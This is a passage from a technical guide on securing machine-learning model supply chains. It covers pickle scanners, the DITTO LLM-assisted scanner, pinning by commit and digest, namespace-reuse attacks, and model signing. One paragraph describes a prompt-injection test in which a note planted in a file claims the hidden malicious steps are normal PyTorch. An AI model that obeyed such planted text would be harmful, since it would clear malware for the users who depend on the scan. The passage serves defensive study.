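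As of August 2026, DepScope, a site that collects reports of software bugs, listed no later flaw in the weights-only unpickler. It listed an unfixed deserialisation flaw in the separate loader for PyTorch's `.pt2` files, but the team can avoid that flaw by refusing `.pt2` files from strangers. For ordinary pickle-based files, the team should use PyTorch 2.10.0 or later and force the weights-only setting on. The model server should still run with few permissions and a memory limit, in case someone finds a third flaw.

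## What model scanners catch and miss

A model scanner inspects a file before anyone loads it and reports suspicious content, whereas a restricted loader applies its rules while the file loads. A team can scan a model without changing the program that serves it, and a scanner can examine files that a restricted loader would refuse. But somebody has to interpret the report, and most of the files that scanners flag are harmless.

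### Reading a pickle file without running it

A pickle program has no loops or conditions, so a scanner can read the opcodes in order without executing them. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub's scanner does this with `genops`, a function in Python's pickletools module, and extracts the names of everything the file would import.

A scanner reading the 30-byte file that prints `hello` finds the strings `builtins` and `print` followed by `STACK_GLOBAL`, and reports an import of `builtins.print` without calling the function. The scan is also quick, because the scanner can skip the raw numbers that fill most of a 14 GB model. Qin and colleagues timed three common scanners on files of up to 31.7 GB, and each averaged about a fifth of a second per file.

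The three scanners are free, and they differ mainly in how they judge the names:

- ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI (now part of Palo Alto Networks), relies mainly on a denylist of dangerous names. It also reads some formats other than pickle.
- Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist and reports any name that isn't on it.
- PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. A name on neither list counts as suspicious.

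Fickling also shows what the file would do with each import. According to Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021), it runs the file symbolically on its own version of the pickle machine, recording each call as an expression instead of executing it. The 30-byte file becomes something like `result = print('hello')`.

A denylist can never be complete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that completing one would require finding every dangerous function in virtually every Python library. To reduce the false alarms that a short allowlist causes, Trail of Bits compiled a second, longer one for machine learning from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories. The longer list leaves out any function that can run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects or start another deserialiser.

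### What the hub's labels mean

Hugging Face's pickle scanner rates each import as innocuous, suspicious or dangerous, and the file's result depends on its worst import. "Safe" means the scanner recognised every import as harmless. "Caution" means at least one import was suspicious, often only because it was unfamiliar, and "unsafe" means at least one was on the dangerous list. Hugging Face maintains the lists on a best-effort basis and warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof".

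The hub also runs the antivirus program ClamAV and commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. In October 2025 it added results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects verdicts from many security tools. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found that the hub gives a file the most severe label from any scanner. This helps when only one scanner detects an attack, but a single false alarm is also enough to mark a file as unsafe.

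Digregorio and colleagues demonstrated both false alarms and missed threats by uploading test models to Hugging Face with its permission. Hugging Face labelled two Keras models "unsafe" although their Lambda layer did nothing. It labelled two malicious models "safe" because they were in the Skops format, a scikit-learn alternative to pickle that none of the scanners supported. A "safe" label can therefore mean that no scanner could check the file. Yet 39 of the 53 practitioners in the researchers' survey said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with scanners.

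A file may also have no label. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* says this can mean the scan is waiting, is still running or has failed.

JFrog's scanner looks for code that runs when a model is loaded, then checks whether that code is malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* says the scanner can clear a model that the hub labels "dangerous" or flag one that the hub does not. Publishers sometimes dispute the labels. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the Luxembourg computer-security centre CIRCL asks how to report a warning on its own model that it believes is wrong.

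Qin and colleagues surveyed popular new repositories and found pickle-scan results for 8,859 files. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Because about a third of the files were marked "caution", users have little reason to take that label seriously.

The researchers then read through all 21 "unsafe" files with pickletools and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models. The survey covered only popular repositories that were still online, so it would have missed malicious models that the hub had removed or that warnings had kept unpopular. It shows that an "unsafe" label on a popular model is often wrong, but doesn't measure how often the label is right on obscure models.

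### Three scanners on the same files

In October 2026 Qin and colleagues published PickleBench, a collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious pickle-based files for testing scanners. The malicious group contains 83 of the 84 files labelled malicious in *PickleBall*'s collection, plus nine that the researchers built to test known weaknesses in scanners. They moved the remaining *PickleBall* file to the benign group after inspecting it and running it in isolation, which shows that even specialists' labels can be wrong.

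The table gives the paper's results for the three scanners and for DITTO, the scanner developed in the paper. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Malicious files flagged, out of 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 76 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 84 |
| Fickling, default list | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 82 |
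| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 92 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that a scanner flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that it passed. Both rates exclude files that the scanner failed to scan. PickleScan therefore has a false-negative rate of 0% even though it produced no verdict on eight of the malicious files. ModelScan passed seven malicious files and couldn't scan another nine.

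PickleScan did slightly better in the researchers' first experiment, on 715 of the same files. It flagged 177 of the 697 benign files it could scan, or 25.4%.

Fickling's 99.5% mostly reflects its default allowlist, which permits only a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, so almost every real model fails. Trail of Bits reports that with the machine-learning list, Fickling passed 99% of clean files and caught every malicious one. But the company made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones, and the clean files came from the same hub as the files used to build the list. A team that tries Fickling should use the machine-learning list and expect a false-alarm rate somewhat above 1%.

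Researchers have also evaded pickle scanners, including the one on Hugging Face.

### Why the same function can be innocent or harmful

All three scanners flagged all 21 of the benign files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". The usual cause was `getattr`, which fetches an object's attribute by name. One of the YOLO models uses it to fetch its detection component's `forward` method, which processes an image. A language model in the benchmark uses it to look up settings, such as how often to save during training. A malicious file could also use `getattr` to fetch a function that runs system commands.

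These files all use `getattr`, but they differ in the object it acts on, the attribute it fetches and what they do with the result. A scanner that checks only the function's name must either flag them all or pass them all. Fickling's longer list doesn't solve this problem, because it excludes functions that read attributes.

### How DITTO examines a file

DITTO tries to determine how a file uses a function. It first passes the file to the framework's own loading function, such as `torch.load`, which finds the pickle data inside the archive. DITTO then intercepts that data just before Python would execute it. A scanner that uses its own rules to find the data may overlook some of it.

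Next, DITTO emulates the pickle machine. It carries out routine opcodes normally, but records imports, calls and changes to objects without performing them. Each result is a placeholder that later steps can refer to. For the 30-byte file, a simplified record would look like this:

```text
v1 = import builtins.print
v2 = call v1 with ('hello',)
```

A real model can produce thousands of steps, most of them harmless. DITTO ignores functions on PyTorch's weights-only list and keeps only the remaining sensitive steps and everything they depend on, which it finds by following the placeholders back. For one malicious model, this reduced 258 steps to two, in which the file imported `eval` and called it on a string of code. Across the benchmark, the average number of steps fell from 2,995 to 404.

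A language model then reads the remaining steps. It is instructed to treat any action other than loading a model's structure and weights as malicious. It describes how the file uses each sensitive function and gives a verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious". The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model accessed through an outside service. A scan took 4.2 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

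### How much the DITTO results prove

DITTO flagged all 92 malicious files in each of three runs, but with so few files, a scanner that misses 3% of malicious files would still catch them all about 6% of the time. The three runs used the same files, so they check whether the verdicts are stable but don't test DITTO on new attacks.

The choice of test files is a bigger limitation. As in the test of the PickleBall loader, most of the malicious files came from earlier searches, and nobody had designed them to defeat the tool being tested. The researchers also designed DITTO after studying how the other scanners failed on 715 files, which make up two-thirds of the benchmark. A fairer test would use new files from people trying to defeat DITTO.

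Results also depend on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO's false alarms fell from seven to three, but it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Most of the missed files were obvious demonstrations that ran a command to print a message, so the disagreement is partly about whether a harmless demonstration counts as malicious. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes. A team would therefore need to repeat the test if it changes the language model or the provider updates it.

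The default model raised 20 false alarms over the three runs. In seven of them, it gave a verdict of "likely malicious" even though it had described the steps as harmless. In the other 13, the extracted steps left out information that would have shown the file was benign.

More seriously, the language model reads text that the attacker wrote. Names and strings from the file appear among the steps, and they may contain instructions to the language model. In one test, Qin and colleagues hid an attack among more than 800 harmless steps and added a note claiming that it was a normal part of PyTorch. DITTO still detected the attack, but a single test with a crude note is weak evidence, and the researchers accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

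The list of extracted steps is readable and doesn't depend on the language model's output, so DITTO is more useful as an aid to a reviewer than as an automatic gate. PickleScan and ModelScan report only that a file imports `getattr`, while DITTO shows what the file fetches with it. A team should still run DITTO on an isolated machine, because DITTO opens the untrusted file with the real framework. If the model being scanned is private, the team should also self-host the language model, since the extracted steps would otherwise go to an outside company.

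### What share of alarms is real

Malicious files are rare, so most alarms are false even when a scanner's false-positive rate is low. Suppose one file in 10,000 is malicious and a scanner detects every malicious file. At DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7%, the 9,999 benign files cause about 70 false alarms, so only about 1.4% of alarms are real. At PickleScan's rate of 25.4%, there are about 2,540 false alarms for each real one.

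If a share *p* of files is malicious and a scanner with no misses has a false-positive rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are real is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*). The table also includes results for *p* = 1/900, roughly the share that Casey and colleagues found in their search of Hugging Face.

| Malicious files | False-positive rate | False alarms per real alarm | Share of alarms that are real |
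|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 70 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25.4% | 2,540 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 900 | 0.7% | 6 | 14% |
| 1 in 900 | 25.4% | 228 | 0.4% |

If one file in 10,000 is malicious, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real, and all four scanners have much higher rates.

The number of alarms matters most to a hub. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company's scanner had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 Hugging Face models. Reviewing those models at ten minutes each would take more than 8,600 hours. A team that adopts a few models a month can investigate every alarm, and should, because an engineer who has dismissed 70 false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

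### What a clean scan is worth

A clean scan lowers the probability that a file is malicious, but that probability was usually low already. If 100 of a million files were malicious, ModelScan would miss about 17 of them, judging by PickleBench, and leave roughly 960,000 benign files unflagged. The chance that a file is malicious would fall from one in 10,000 before the scan to about one in 55,000 for an unflagged file.

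That estimate assumes attackers like those in the benchmark. But anyone can download the free scanners and test a file on them before uploading it. If an attacker has done this, a clean result from the same scanner is almost no evidence that the file is safe. A clean scan is therefore least reassuring against a targeted attack on one company.

A clean pickle scan also doesn't cover safetensors files, chat templates or backdoors in the weights.

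The team should run the scanner on its own copy of the model and distinguish a clean result from a failed scan. PickleScan's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists three exit codes: 0 if the scan found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. A deployment script that stops only on 1 would let through every file that PickleScan couldn't read. The script should continue only on 0 and check that the report's count of scanned files matches the number of pickle files in the repository. Even then, the team should load the file with a restricted loader or convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine.

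## Digests: fixing exactly which bytes are used

A scan result applies only to the bytes that were scanned. If the server later fetches the model by name, it may receive different, unscanned bytes. A team can prevent this by recording the digest of each scanned file and rejecting any file whose digest doesn't match.

### Names, tags and commit identifiers

A Hugging Face address such as `example-org/chat-7b` consists of a publisher and a repository name. The repository's history is a series of commits, each recording the complete set of files at one moment. People usually refer to a commit through a branch or a tag. The `main` branch moves to the newest commit whenever the publisher uploads something. A tag such as `v1.0` conventionally marks a finished release, so users expect it to stay on the same commit, but Git lets the publisher delete it or move it to another.

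*Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) compared successive archived copies of public source-code repositories from 2016 to 2025 and found 10.2 million tag alterations in about 189,000 repositories, or 0.41% of the repositories with tags. Nearly 94% of the alterations were deletions. In the other 626,008 cases the tag pointed somewhere new, and in 68% of these the files had changed. GitHub repositories with more than 500 stars were about 30 times as likely to have an altered tag as those with one star or none. The study covers code hosts, so it doesn't give a rate for model hubs, but Hugging Face's repositories use the same kind of tag.

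In March 2025 attackers moved the tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, a component that many projects run when they build software on GitHub. In one copy of that repository, Rapaport and colleagues found 346 tags that moved to the same malicious commit on one day. The new code wrote passwords and access tokens from the build machines into log files. Of those tags, 340 had not moved for at least 148 days before that, so long stability did not protect a tag from being moved.

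A commit identifier can't move in this way, because Git calculates it from the name and contents of every file, the commit message, the date and the previous commit's identifier. Git can use SHA-1 or SHA-256, and Hugging Face's identifiers have 40 hexadecimal digits, the length of a SHA-1 digest. The hub stores large files outside Git and replaces each one with a small pointer file that contains the real file's SHA-256 digest, so the commit identifier covers the weights indirectly.

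SHA-1 is the weaker of the two functions. Since 2017 researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 digest. They have to build both files together, so a dishonest publisher might prepare such a pair, but nobody knows a practical way to match the digest of a commit that an honest publisher has already made. A more immediate weakness is that the usual download tools request a commit's files without recalculating its identifier, so they rely on the hub to send the right files.

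Container registries also let users refer to an image by tag or by digest. A tag such as `model-server:1.4` can later point to a different image. A digest such as `model-server@sha256:…` identifies a short document that lists the digest of each part of the image, and the software that downloads the image checks each part against that list.

| Reference | What it identifies | Hash function | Can it lead to different bytes later? |
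|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face branch, such as `main` | The newest commit on the branch | None | Yes |
| Hugging Face tag, such as `v1.0` | The commit that the publisher last attached it to | None | Yes |
| Hugging Face commit identifier | All files in one commit | SHA-1, with SHA-256 for large files | No, if the hub is honest |
| Path in an object store | Whatever files are there now | None | Yes |
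| Container tag | The image that the publisher last attached it to | None | Yes |
| Container digest | One image and all its parts | Usually SHA-256 | No |

### Pinning a revision in code

To pin a dependency means to request one fixed version of it. Hugging Face's loading functions have a `revision` parameter for this purpose, as *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of how open-source projects reuse trained models, explains:

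```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "example-org/chat-7b",
    revision="3f9a1c0b7e52d4886a1f0c9be47d2350a6c81e94",
)
```

The `revision` parameter also accepts branches and tags, which don't fix the bytes because they can be moved to another commit. Bandit's *B615* rule warns about Hugging Face downloads with no revision, or with a revision set to `main` or a tag such as `v1.0.0`. The team has to pass the same commit hash when it loads the tokenizer, because that is a separate request. If `auto_map` refers to Python code in another repository, that code needs its own pin, which Transformers calls `code_revision`.

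Without a pin, a server may combine files from two versions even in a single start. According to an answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, `snapshot_download` looks up the branch once and takes every file from the resulting commit, but functions that fetch one file at a time generally don't. The timing flaw in diffusers also depended on the gap between two requests.

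*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in programs that use language models, lists missing version pins, mainly for practical reasons. Without a pin, a system's behaviour can change even if nobody edits its source code, and an engineer investigating a bad answer can't tell which model produced it.

Application code rarely seems to check the bytes it downloads. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's scanner had flagged and found 3,757 of them mentioned in public code on GitHub. They then extracted 195 recurring patterns from 1,156 Python files that use such models, and none contained a hash check. The conditions before loading only chose a model or looked for a copy already on the disk. The method finds patterns that recur across projects, so it would miss a check that only a few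 projects make, and it doesn't cover checks outside the Python code. Even so, a team shouldn't assume that an open-source application verifies the models it downloads.

### A manifest for the 14 GB model

The model in the running example is a directory, but a hash function takes a single series of bytes. Kliukovkin therefore defines a model's digest over a manifest, a list of the artifact's files with the digest of each. A digest of the files joined end to end would stay the same if someone renamed a file or moved bytes from the end of one file to the start of the next.

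Suppose the team's copy contains four files. On Linux, two commands create the manifest and calculate its digest:

```sh
sha256sum chat_template.jinja config.json model.safetensors tokenizer.json > manifest.txt
sha256sum manifest.txt
```

The manifest is 329 bytes long and has four lines, each with a 64-digit hexadecimal digest and a filename. The lines have to stay in the same order, because reordering them would change the manifest's digest.

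Now suppose someone edits one character of `config.json` and changes the number of layers from 32 to 31. The table shows the effect, with invented digests shortened to eight digits:

| File | Digest before the edit | Digest after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| `chat_template.jinja` | `41d0c7e2` | `41d0c7e2` |
| `config.json` | `9b52f6a8` | `27c4e8f3` |
| `model.safetensors` | `c83e10d5` | `c83e10d5` |
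| `tokenizer.json` | `5f7a946b` | `5f7a946b` |
| `manifest.txt` | `e60b2d91` | `b1953a7c` |

Even a small edit to a file produces a digest that bears no resemblance to the old one. For example, the SHA-256 digest of `hello` begins with `2cf24dba`, while that of `Hello` begins with `185f8db3`.

The edited configuration would make the loader build the model without its last layer. The weights are unchanged, so a team that had recorded only the digest of the 14 GB weights file would not detect the edit. The manifest's digest covers all four files, so it would change, and comparing the two manifests line by line would show which file was edited.

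Running `sha256sum --check manifest.txt` later recalculates the digests and reports any file that differs. The command ignores files that aren't in the manifest, so an attacker could add a `pytorch_model.bin` or a Python file to the directory without causing an error. The team's script must also reject any unlisted file.

Anyone who can alter the model in the company's object store can probably alter a manifest stored beside it. The team should therefore keep the manifest's digest somewhere with different write permissions, such as the deployment specification. With that one digest, the team can check the manifest and then use it to check the model files.

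### When somebody else takes over the name

An attacker can sometimes replace a model without stealing an account or gaining access to storage. In the Unit 42 report *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name. The new owner could then create a repository with the old model's name, and every program that requested the model by name would receive the new files.

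The danger is harder to notice if the publisher transferred its models to another account before deleting the old one, as a company might after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs that use the old address continue to work. If somebody registers the old name and creates a repository at the old address, the redirect ends and those programs load a different model from that repository without interruption. If the publisher had only deleted the account, requests would fail until the attacker's repository appeared, which would give users a chance to notice.

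Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud platforms with catalogues of models to deploy. Both catalogues listed models whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each test, the researchers registered one abandoned name and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. On Vertex AI they reached the container that ran the model, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure they gained the permissions of the serving endpoint. They removed the malicious code after each test.

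They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim, sometimes only as a default setting or in an example. Google, which learned of the problem in February 2025, now scans its catalogue daily for models without a publisher and blocks their deployment. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk remained for anyone who fetched models by name alone.

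A similar problem arises when a program searches a private registry and a public one together. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, describes how an attacker publishes a package with the same name as a company's internal package but a higher version number, and the program selects the attacker's copy. A digest prevents this substitution, whichever registry supplies the package.

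### Testing the pin against each case

Pinning a model to a commit identifier works well against an attacker who takes over the repository's name. The attacker's new repository has no commit with the old identifier, so the download fails. To make it succeed, the attacker would have to upload the original files and history, and the team would then receive the model it had chosen.

Specifying a Git commit doesn't help with the company's own object store, which doesn't use Git. The address `s3://models/chat-7b/` leads to whatever files are there, so only comparing them with the manifest would reveal an alteration. The same comparison would detect a hub sending the wrong files for a correct commit, which an intruder on its servers could make it do.

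| Event | Model requested by name | Model requested by commit | Files checked against the team's manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher, or a thief with its password, uploads new files | Server loads them | Server loads the old files | Server refuses the new files |
| Somebody registers the deleted publisher's name | Server loads the attacker's files | Download fails | Server refuses the attacker's files |
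| An intruder makes the hub send altered files | Server loads them | Server usually loads them | Server refuses them |
| An insider alters the company's copy | Server loads it | Doesn't apply to the copy | Server refuses it |
| The publisher deletes the repository | Download fails | Download fails | Works if the team kept a copy |
| The model was malicious when the team chose it | Server loads it | Server loads it | Server loads it |

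Pinning turns some attacks into outages, because the server won't start without the pinned files. Deleting those files also causes an outage, even if no attacker is involved. Nixpkgs is a large software collection that records the digest of each package's source. When Rapaport and colleagues tried to rebuild packages from it without using its store of saved copies, seven failed because of altered tags. In four cases the tag no longer existed, and in the other three the digest no longer matched. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that teams keep a copy of important models in storage they control. For the running example, this takes 14 GB.

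A digest check can fail without an attack. In 2025 the maintainers of a Go library from Google deleted version 0.20.4 and republished it with additional changes. Users' tools reported a mismatch, and the maintainers had to release version 0.20.5 to replace it. The server still shouldn't start in such a case, because a mismatch doesn't show whether the publisher was careless or hostile. Someone then has to compare the versions.

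The manifest also doesn't protect the files after the check. Kliukovkin points out that Kubernetes doesn't run a pod's init containers again when only the main container restarts. A server that crashes and restarts would therefore reread the downloaded files without a new check. Mounting the model as read-only in the server's container reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### The cost of hashing

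Hashing 14 GB takes some seconds of processor time, but the delay depends mainly on when the hashing happens. Kliukovkin timed downloads from an object store on the same machine, with SHA-256 calculated either as the data arrived or in a second pass afterwards:

| Size of the model | Download only | Hash during the download | Hash after the download |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s (+0.05%) | 203.6 s (+7.0%) |
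| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s (less than 0.1% difference) | 3,406.8 s (+53.4%) |

Hashing during the download adds almost no time because the processor can hash data faster than the disk and network deliver it. The second pass was slow for the 140 GB model because the machine had 32 GB of memory, which could hold the recently read 14 GB model but not the larger one, so the larger one had to be read from disk again.

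The percentages are specific to that machine, whose disk could transfer only about 130 MB a second. The extra 13.3 seconds for the smaller model correspond to hashing about 1 GB a second, and the extra 1,186 seconds for the larger one to 118 MB a second, close to the disk's limit. A faster disk would therefore greatly shorten the second pass. But a download that arrives at several gigabytes a second would have to wait for a single processor core to hash it. Publishers usually split large models into several files, which a program can hash in parallel.

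Two research groups have moved the hashing to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. An ordinary SHA-256 calculation is hard to speed up this way because each step depends on the result of the previous one. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses a Merkle tree instead. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, which a GPU can hash independently, thousands at a time, and then hashes the results in pairs until one digest is left.

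Sentry's fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU, depending on the model and the hash function. The largest figure is for SHA-3 on GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, so the gains for that function were smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times on the main test card across three versions of the program. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the gain reached 52 times. One version first copies the weights into a continuous block, which doubles the memory they need and adds 8.6 GB for GPT2-XL. The fastest version needed only 54 MB of extra memory. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs.

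Besides speed, one reason to hash on the GPU is that some systems load weights directly from storage into GPU memory, so the CPU never handles them. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) argue in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that in other systems, somebody could alter the weights after the CPU has checked them and before the GPU uses them. Their Intel Labs design runs the check and the model on the same processor. Full protection against tampering with the check itself would depend on a future connection between Intel's protected virtual machines and GPUs.

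Spoczynski and Melara expect the time to check a 100 GB model to fall from minutes to seconds. They also estimate that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which is 1.4 to 2.8 GB a second. At that rate, the 100 GB model would take about a minute, so their current figure of several minutes looks high.

GPU hashing would help the team with the 14 GB model very little. Hashing during the download adds almost no time, and Sentry covers only the weights, so the team would still have to check the configuration, tokenizer and template separately. Sentry also checks the weights only once they are in GPU memory, which is too late to stop code in a pickle file. GPU hashing makes more sense for a company that checks very large models before every use. The company would need to record the Merkle digests itself, because they don't match the SHA-256 digests that hubs publish.

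### What a pin can't fix

A malicious file has a valid digest like any other file, so pinning a Mir2k model by digest would have kept out the later template but not the trojan. The team therefore has to inspect the model before recording its digest. It should also download the files only once, inspect that copy and calculate the manifest from it, since a second download might differ.

A pin also keeps known flaws in place. If the publisher fixes a dangerous line in the model's custom code or an error in its chat template, a team with an old pin keeps running the old version until somebody changes the pin. Nothing on the server indicates that a newer version exists. The team needs a regular reminder to check for new commits and read the publisher's announcements, and a named person responsible for doing so.

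*LLM Code Smells* recommends reviewing each new version like a change to the source code. Rapaport and colleagues advise recording the readable version name next to the digest, so that people can tell which release they are running. When the publisher releases a new commit, the team can download it separately, create a second manifest and compare it with the first. The commit identifier may have changed only because the publisher corrected a typo in the model card. If the manifests differ only in `chat_template.jinja`, the reviewer has a few dozen lines to read, and the earlier review of the other three files still applies.

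## Signatures and provenance: who made the model and from what

The team's digests reveal any change since its first download, but they can't show whether the bytes "were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). A signature helps because the publisher calculates the digests before the files leave its own systems. A provenance attestation adds a signed statement of who made the model, how and from what.

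### Inside a model signature

The main signing format made for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the signature as a separate file that covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer as one unit. The file is usually called `model.sig` and sits beside the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that putting the signature inside the model would mean changing every model format.

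A single signature over the whole model also shows which files belong together. Red Hat notes that if the publisher signed each file separately, a user could combine validly signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights and an old configuration.

From the inside out, an OMS signature has four layers:

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| File digests | The name and digest of each file |
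| in-toto statement | The file list, the model's name and root digest, and the type of claim |
| Signing envelope (DSSE) | The statement and the signature over it |
| Sigstore bundle | The envelope, plus the key, certificate or log entry needed to check it |

The innermost layer is a manifest much like the team's own. The signing tool puts it into a statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for signed claims about software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each statement has a subject (the artifacts it applies to, with their digests), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). For the team's four files, a simplified statement with invented digests would look like this:

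```json
{
  "subject": [{"name": "chat-7b", "digest": {"sha256": "a4f07c19"}}],
  "predicateType": "model_signing/signature/v1.0",
  "predicate": {
    "resources": [
      {"name": "chat_template.jinja", "digest": "41d0c7e2"},
      {"name": "config.json", "digest": "9b52f6a8"},
      {"name": "model.safetensors", "digest": "c83e10d5"},
      {"name": "tokenizer.json", "digest": "5f7a946b"}
    ]
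  }
}
```

The digest in the subject is the root digest, which the tool calculates from the file digests. It doesn't match the digest of the team's `manifest.txt`, because the tool arranges the list differently. Descriptions of this layer differ. securesign's *Model Transparency*, a copy of the tool's manual, lists the files as subjects, while the GitHub user ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, gives the root digest as the subject. The developers changed the format before version 1.0, so anyone writing a script to read these statements should look at a real signature first.

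The signature in the Dead Simple Signing Envelope covers both the statement and a label for its content type, so nobody can present the signed bytes as another kind of document. The outer bundle has the same form whichever signing method the publisher used.

### Signing with a long-lived key

The traditional method uses one pair of keys for many models:

1. The publisher generates a key pair, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
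2. The signing tool hashes the model's files, builds the statement and signs it with the private key.
3. The publisher uploads `model.sig` with the model.
4. The team obtains the public key from a source it trusts, and its tool checks the signature.
5. The tool hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the signed list.

In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting `config.json` from a signed model was enough to make verification fail.

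The check adds little time. An April 2024 version of the project's manual, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, gives 2.1 seconds to sign a 14 GB model and 1.8 seconds to verify it. Verification therefore ran at nearly 8 GB a second, so the tool was probably hashing in parallel and reading files already in memory.

The main drawback of this method is that the publisher has to protect the private key for years. Anyone who steals the key can sign models as the publisher until users learn to reject that key.

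### Signing with Sigstore

Sigstore is a set of free services that lets a publisher sign with an online account instead of a long-lived key:

1. The publisher logs in to an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token that names the account. An automated training job can use its own identity instead.
2. The signing tool creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
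3. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. On the public service it is valid for ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the statement and records the event in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to remove old ones.
5. The tool discards the private key.

The team's tool later checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the log contains the signature, and that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, these checks let users verify a model even after its certificate has expired. The tool then compares the signer's identity with the one the team expects and hashes the files as before.

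Sigstore's public log lets a publisher see when somebody signs in its name. But it also shows everyone which account signed and when, so a company that wants to keep this private has to run its own copy.

### What the verifier has to specify

Anyone with an account at a supported provider can get a Sigstore certificate. A valid signature therefore means little until the team has decided whose signature it will accept. The command for a model signed with Sigstore requires two values for this:

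```sh
model_signing verify chat-7b \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity release@example.org \
  --identity-provider "$ISSUER"
```

The identity is the account or automated job that signed the model. For GitHub's build service, the job's name includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch, so a team can accept signatures from one release process and reject all others from the same repository. The issuer is the identity provider that confirmed the identity. Both have to match the expected values, because the same email address or username may belong to somebody else at another provider.

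These values must come from somewhere other than the model's repository, because an attacker who replaces the model can also replace the instructions in its model card. A script that reads the identity from `model.sig` and passes it back to the command would accept anyone's signature.

The command has no option for an expected model name or version. If a publisher signs fifty models with one identity, an attacker could replace the team's model with any of the other forty-nine and the signature would still verify. The team has to compare the root digest, or at least the name in the statement, with that of the model it selected. The name is weaker evidence because it may be only the name of the folder the publisher signed.

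CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, ideally when training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It recommends verifying the signature as late as possible, just before the server loads the files. A Kubernetes operator can run this check inside the cluster. The team should use version 1.0.1 of the tool or later, because in earlier versions the command could report success even when verification had failed, according to Sigstore's *Releases*.

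### Which models have signatures

Among the large hubs, NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing models. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. It signs just before publication, so the signature doesn't cover anything that happened earlier. The signature on Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, shows that NVIDIA published these files, not that Meta did. NVIDIA uses a conventional certificate, which users download from the same service as the models, so an intruder on that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. To detect this, a team should save the certificate once and compare later copies with it.

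IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore and tells users which identity to expect, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental.

An OpenSSF case study describes a prototype that automatically signs models as they are uploaded to Kaggle, Google's data-science site. In July 2026 the project's leader, Mihai Maruseac, said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that Kaggle's upload library creates the signature and Kaggle's servers verify it. Neither source gives the share of Kaggle's models that are signed.

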